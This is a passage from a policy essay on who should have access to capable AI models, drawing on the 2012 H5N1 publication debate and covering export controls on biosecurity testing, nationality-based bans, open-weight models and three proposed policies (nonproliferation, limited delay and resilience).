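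In March the board reversed itself. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members read revised manuscripts, questioned the scientists and heard a classified briefing, then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and that an American decision to withhold them would damage international cooperation.

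The six dissenters concluded that the viruses in the same Fouchier manuscript did seem to have both properties, so the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that health services could use the mutation data soon, because existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible flu before it had spread.

The government accepted the recommendation in April, and revised versions of both papers came out that year. Flu researchers had also agreed to pause this kind of work. According to the New York Academy of Sciences, the pause ended only in early 2013, after the health department had proposed a framework for deciding which such experiments to fund. Attention thus moved from papers to experiments, as the board had also urged, since it is late to discover a danger once a manuscript is finished.

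Both sides can cite this episode. Supporters of openness can point out that a panel of specialists first recommended censorship, then changed its mind once it knew more. Their opponents can reply that a third of the panel still thought publication dangerous. The most uncomfortable lesson for anyone who runs an AI model may be how hard the judgement was. Eighteen voting experts spent months on two papers and could not agree on what one of them enabled, while a filter has to judge millions of answers a day.

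However, a public interface removes part of the dilemma of 2012. The majority and the dissenters agreed that science badly needed a way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them. Unlike a journal, a provider can answer a vetted flu laboratory in full and refuse everyone else. Trusted access is an attempt to provide such a way, though current programmes still leave out many scientists with good reasons to ask. A private answer also adds nothing to shared science until somebody publishes it and others can check it, so the traditional case for open exchange supports publication more than access to a model.

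Restriction can also hinder research on the danger itself. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, many of whom are not American. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that showing the results to a British colleague in California may be a deemed export, which can require a licence. Getting one can take a month or more, while companies try to finish such tests in weeks. A company can then delay its model, leave out the foreign experts or risk breaking the law.

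The problem is worse under the military rules (ITAR) than under the dual-use rules (EAR). The EAR let Americans share certain biological technology without a licence with the 43 members of the Australia Group, mostly Western governments that coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials. ITAR's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Because the EAR also ban helping weapons programmes, a cautious researcher might fear that getting a model to describe a weapon counts as helping to design one. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, but want the government to confirm this.

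They do not name a test that the law delayed or spoiled, and their closest evidence is a complaint from OpenAI, which asked the White House in October 2025 for a general authorisation. They also give the best counterargument: if a company could be liable when its public model gives controlled information to foreigners, it has a good reason to test the model carefully before releasing it. Their remedy is a narrow exemption for approved testers, with staff screening, retained records and audits. This would fix a rule that burdens the wrong people without requiring anything to be opened to the public.

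### Who gets shut out?

People who call for broad access often describe it as democratising AI. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase: more people using AI, more people helping to develop it, more people sharing in the profits, and more people having a say in how it is governed.

A public interface clearly serves the first of these. It does less for development, because providers keep the weights and forbid customers to train rival models on the answers, and it does nothing in particular to spread the profits. A say in governance could reduce access, since the public might well vote to keep some abilities off the open market, so calling access democratic does not settle who should have it.

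The fairness argument is most persuasive when access depends on nationality. The June order applied to foreign nationals whatever they wanted the models for, and the legal technology company Legion complained that its Canadian teams had lost access. HSF Kramer notes that an international company's staff in the United States might have a tool that they may not share with foreign colleagues, even in the same office. A university laboratory in Nairobi cannot use OpenAI's academic route to its biology model, however careful its scientists are.

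Nationality is also as crude a guide to danger as location. Supporters of such bans can argue, as Anthropic did, that a state may force its companies to hand over what they learn. That is a fair reason for caution about large customers with ties to a rival government, but a much weaker one for excluding a Canadian lawyer.

The better reply to the fairness argument concerns people who never use the model. If someone used a model's help to start an epidemic, most of the victims would have had no part in the decision to offer that help, and countries with weak health services would probably suffer most. Fairness to these victims may justify refusing some questions, but only if the refusal applies to everyone without a vetted reason to ask, wherever they live. A filter on a few dangerous subjects restricts a student in Lagos no more than a student in Boston, unlike a ban by country.

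### Who decides, and where do users go?

Restriction also lets a few companies, and the government that can give them orders, decide who may use the most capable models. HSF Kramer describes American policy in 2026 as an attempt to secure unfettered access for the government while curtailing access for businesses, governments and individuals abroad. The firm also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. A staged release may be sensible for security, but it also gives an approved bank or software company weeks of use that its competitors do not get.

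Broad access to an interface only partly reduces the provider's power, because the provider still sets the price and the rules and can switch the interface off. Releasing the weights takes away much more of that power. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US Commerce Department report, lists benefits of open weights: they let organisations with less money take part in research, weaken the market control of a few large developers, and allow a hospital or bank to use a model without sending its data to anyone else.

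The reply is that released weights spread the power to do harm in the same way, and nobody can withdraw them. The benefits also spread less evenly than supporters of release suggest, because few hospitals could run the largest open-weight models on their own machines.

Users who lose access may also switch to other models. HSF Kramer advises businesses to plan for suddenly losing an American model. A Chinese open-weight model is an obvious backup because no government order can take away a copy that a company already holds. Stamos thought that Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws.

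It is hard to tell how many users move for this reason. Download counts and market shares would not distinguish them from people who choose an open model because it is cheap or because they can modify it. The June shutdown was a poor test because it lasted only 18 days and left Anthropic's other models running. The trade in resold Claude accounts in China suggests that some people who lose access would rather evade a ban than settle for another model, but we can learn little from it about those who switched.

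A provider cannot monitor dangerous users who leave its service. Suppose its checks would catch 95 of every 100 dangerous users who stay. If a ban drives 40 of the 100 to models they run on their own machines, the checks would catch only 57 of the remaining 60, and the other 40 would continue unobserved. The ban may still be worthwhile if those 40 end up with a much weaker model, but not if their new model is just as good for their purpose. Which outcome is more likely depends on how far behind the open models are.

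### What the American government thought in 2024

In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA reported that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it against agreed thresholds and be ready to act. That evidence would include measurements of the lag between closed and open models.

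This answer was reasonable at the time, but much of it is now out of date. Researchers have measured the lag repeatedly and mostly put it at several months. In 2024, most arguments about these risks concerned what might happen later, but researchers have since seen open-weight models produce working cyber attacks. The agency had warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability.

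The developers releasing open-weight models have changed too. NTIA named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as examples of developers that had released weights. Five of the seven are American and none is Chinese, so an American restriction would have covered most of the list. Several of the most capable open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI, which an American rule on releasing weights would not bind. When the US government finally restricted access to models, in June 2026, it restricted closed ones.

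### Three policies

Three proposals from 2025 start from the same fact, that dangerous abilities tend to spread, and recommend different things.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to treat advanced AI somewhat as they treat materials for weapons of mass destruction. Their strategy combines deterrence between rival states, national competitiveness, and nonproliferation, which is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. To limit proliferation, governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their model weights, and models would have safeguards against dangerous requests. Only the safeguards directly affect what an ordinary user can learn from a public interface.

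Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that once one company has reached a given level of AI ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, so more and more people can afford to. Stopping all of them would, in her view, take increasingly intrusive controls. She would instead use the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen society's defences.

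In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and concentrates power in a few companies, which makes society more fragile if one of them fails. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit harm no matter who has the model. The best place to stop a fraudulent email, for instance, is the recipient's email system, because a model asked to write a persuasive message lacks information about what the sender will do with it.

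| | Nonproliferation | Limited delay | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep dangerous abilities from rogue actors | Prepare before an ability spreads | Limit harm after it has spread |
| Main tools | Controls on chips, security for weights, safeguards on models | Early warning, then a push on defences | Better defences in the places attackers target |
| What it costs honest users | Refusals and checks for as long as the policy lasts | At most a wait for some new abilities | Little, apart from paying for the defences |
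| How it fails | Somebody releases an equal model | Defenders waste the time or need more of it | One attack does more harm than society can absorb |

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the hardest problem for nonproliferation. If an open-weight model can give the same help a few months later, safeguards on closed models are justified only by the abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that chip controls and better protection against copying would lengthen the lag. These measures might do so, but they constrain developers and don't affect a model that is already on the internet.

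Toner's proposal fits this timing better, but it depends on defenders using the time. In August 2026 OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* similarly argued that there is a "limited window" before attacks with AI become far more common. A few months is short compared with the backlog in Anthropic's figures. Even if all 629 patches had come in the seven months after Project Glasswing began in April, the rate would be about 90 a month, and the other 4,458 reported flaws would take just over four years. Some of those reports are minor or mistaken, and serious flaws get attention sooner (in May, the average serious flaw took two weeks to patch). Still, open models would catch up long before maintainers finished the list. More money for maintainers might improve security as much as another month of delay.

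Resilience seems to work best against frequent attacks that each do limited damage, such as fraud and most hacking, because defenders can learn from the ones that succeed. It looks less suited to pandemics, since there may be only one and the first failure could be the catastrophe. In biology, resilience would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures are worth having even if no AI model ever helps a terrorist, because they also protect against accidents and natural disease. But they take years to build, and closed models lead open ones by only a few months.

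The three policies therefore differ less over the next few months than over what comes after. All three are compatible with vetting access to a new ability, at least if the restriction is narrow and has an end date. A supporter of nonproliferation would keep the restriction while it still stops someone. Toner would let it lapse once the ability is widely available, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on defences from the start. In cyber security, letting it lapse seems right, because a lead that has run out protects nobody and defenders need the tools. In biology, the defences will not be ready when the lead runs out, and no rule about public interfaces can extend that lead if somebody else publishes the model weights.
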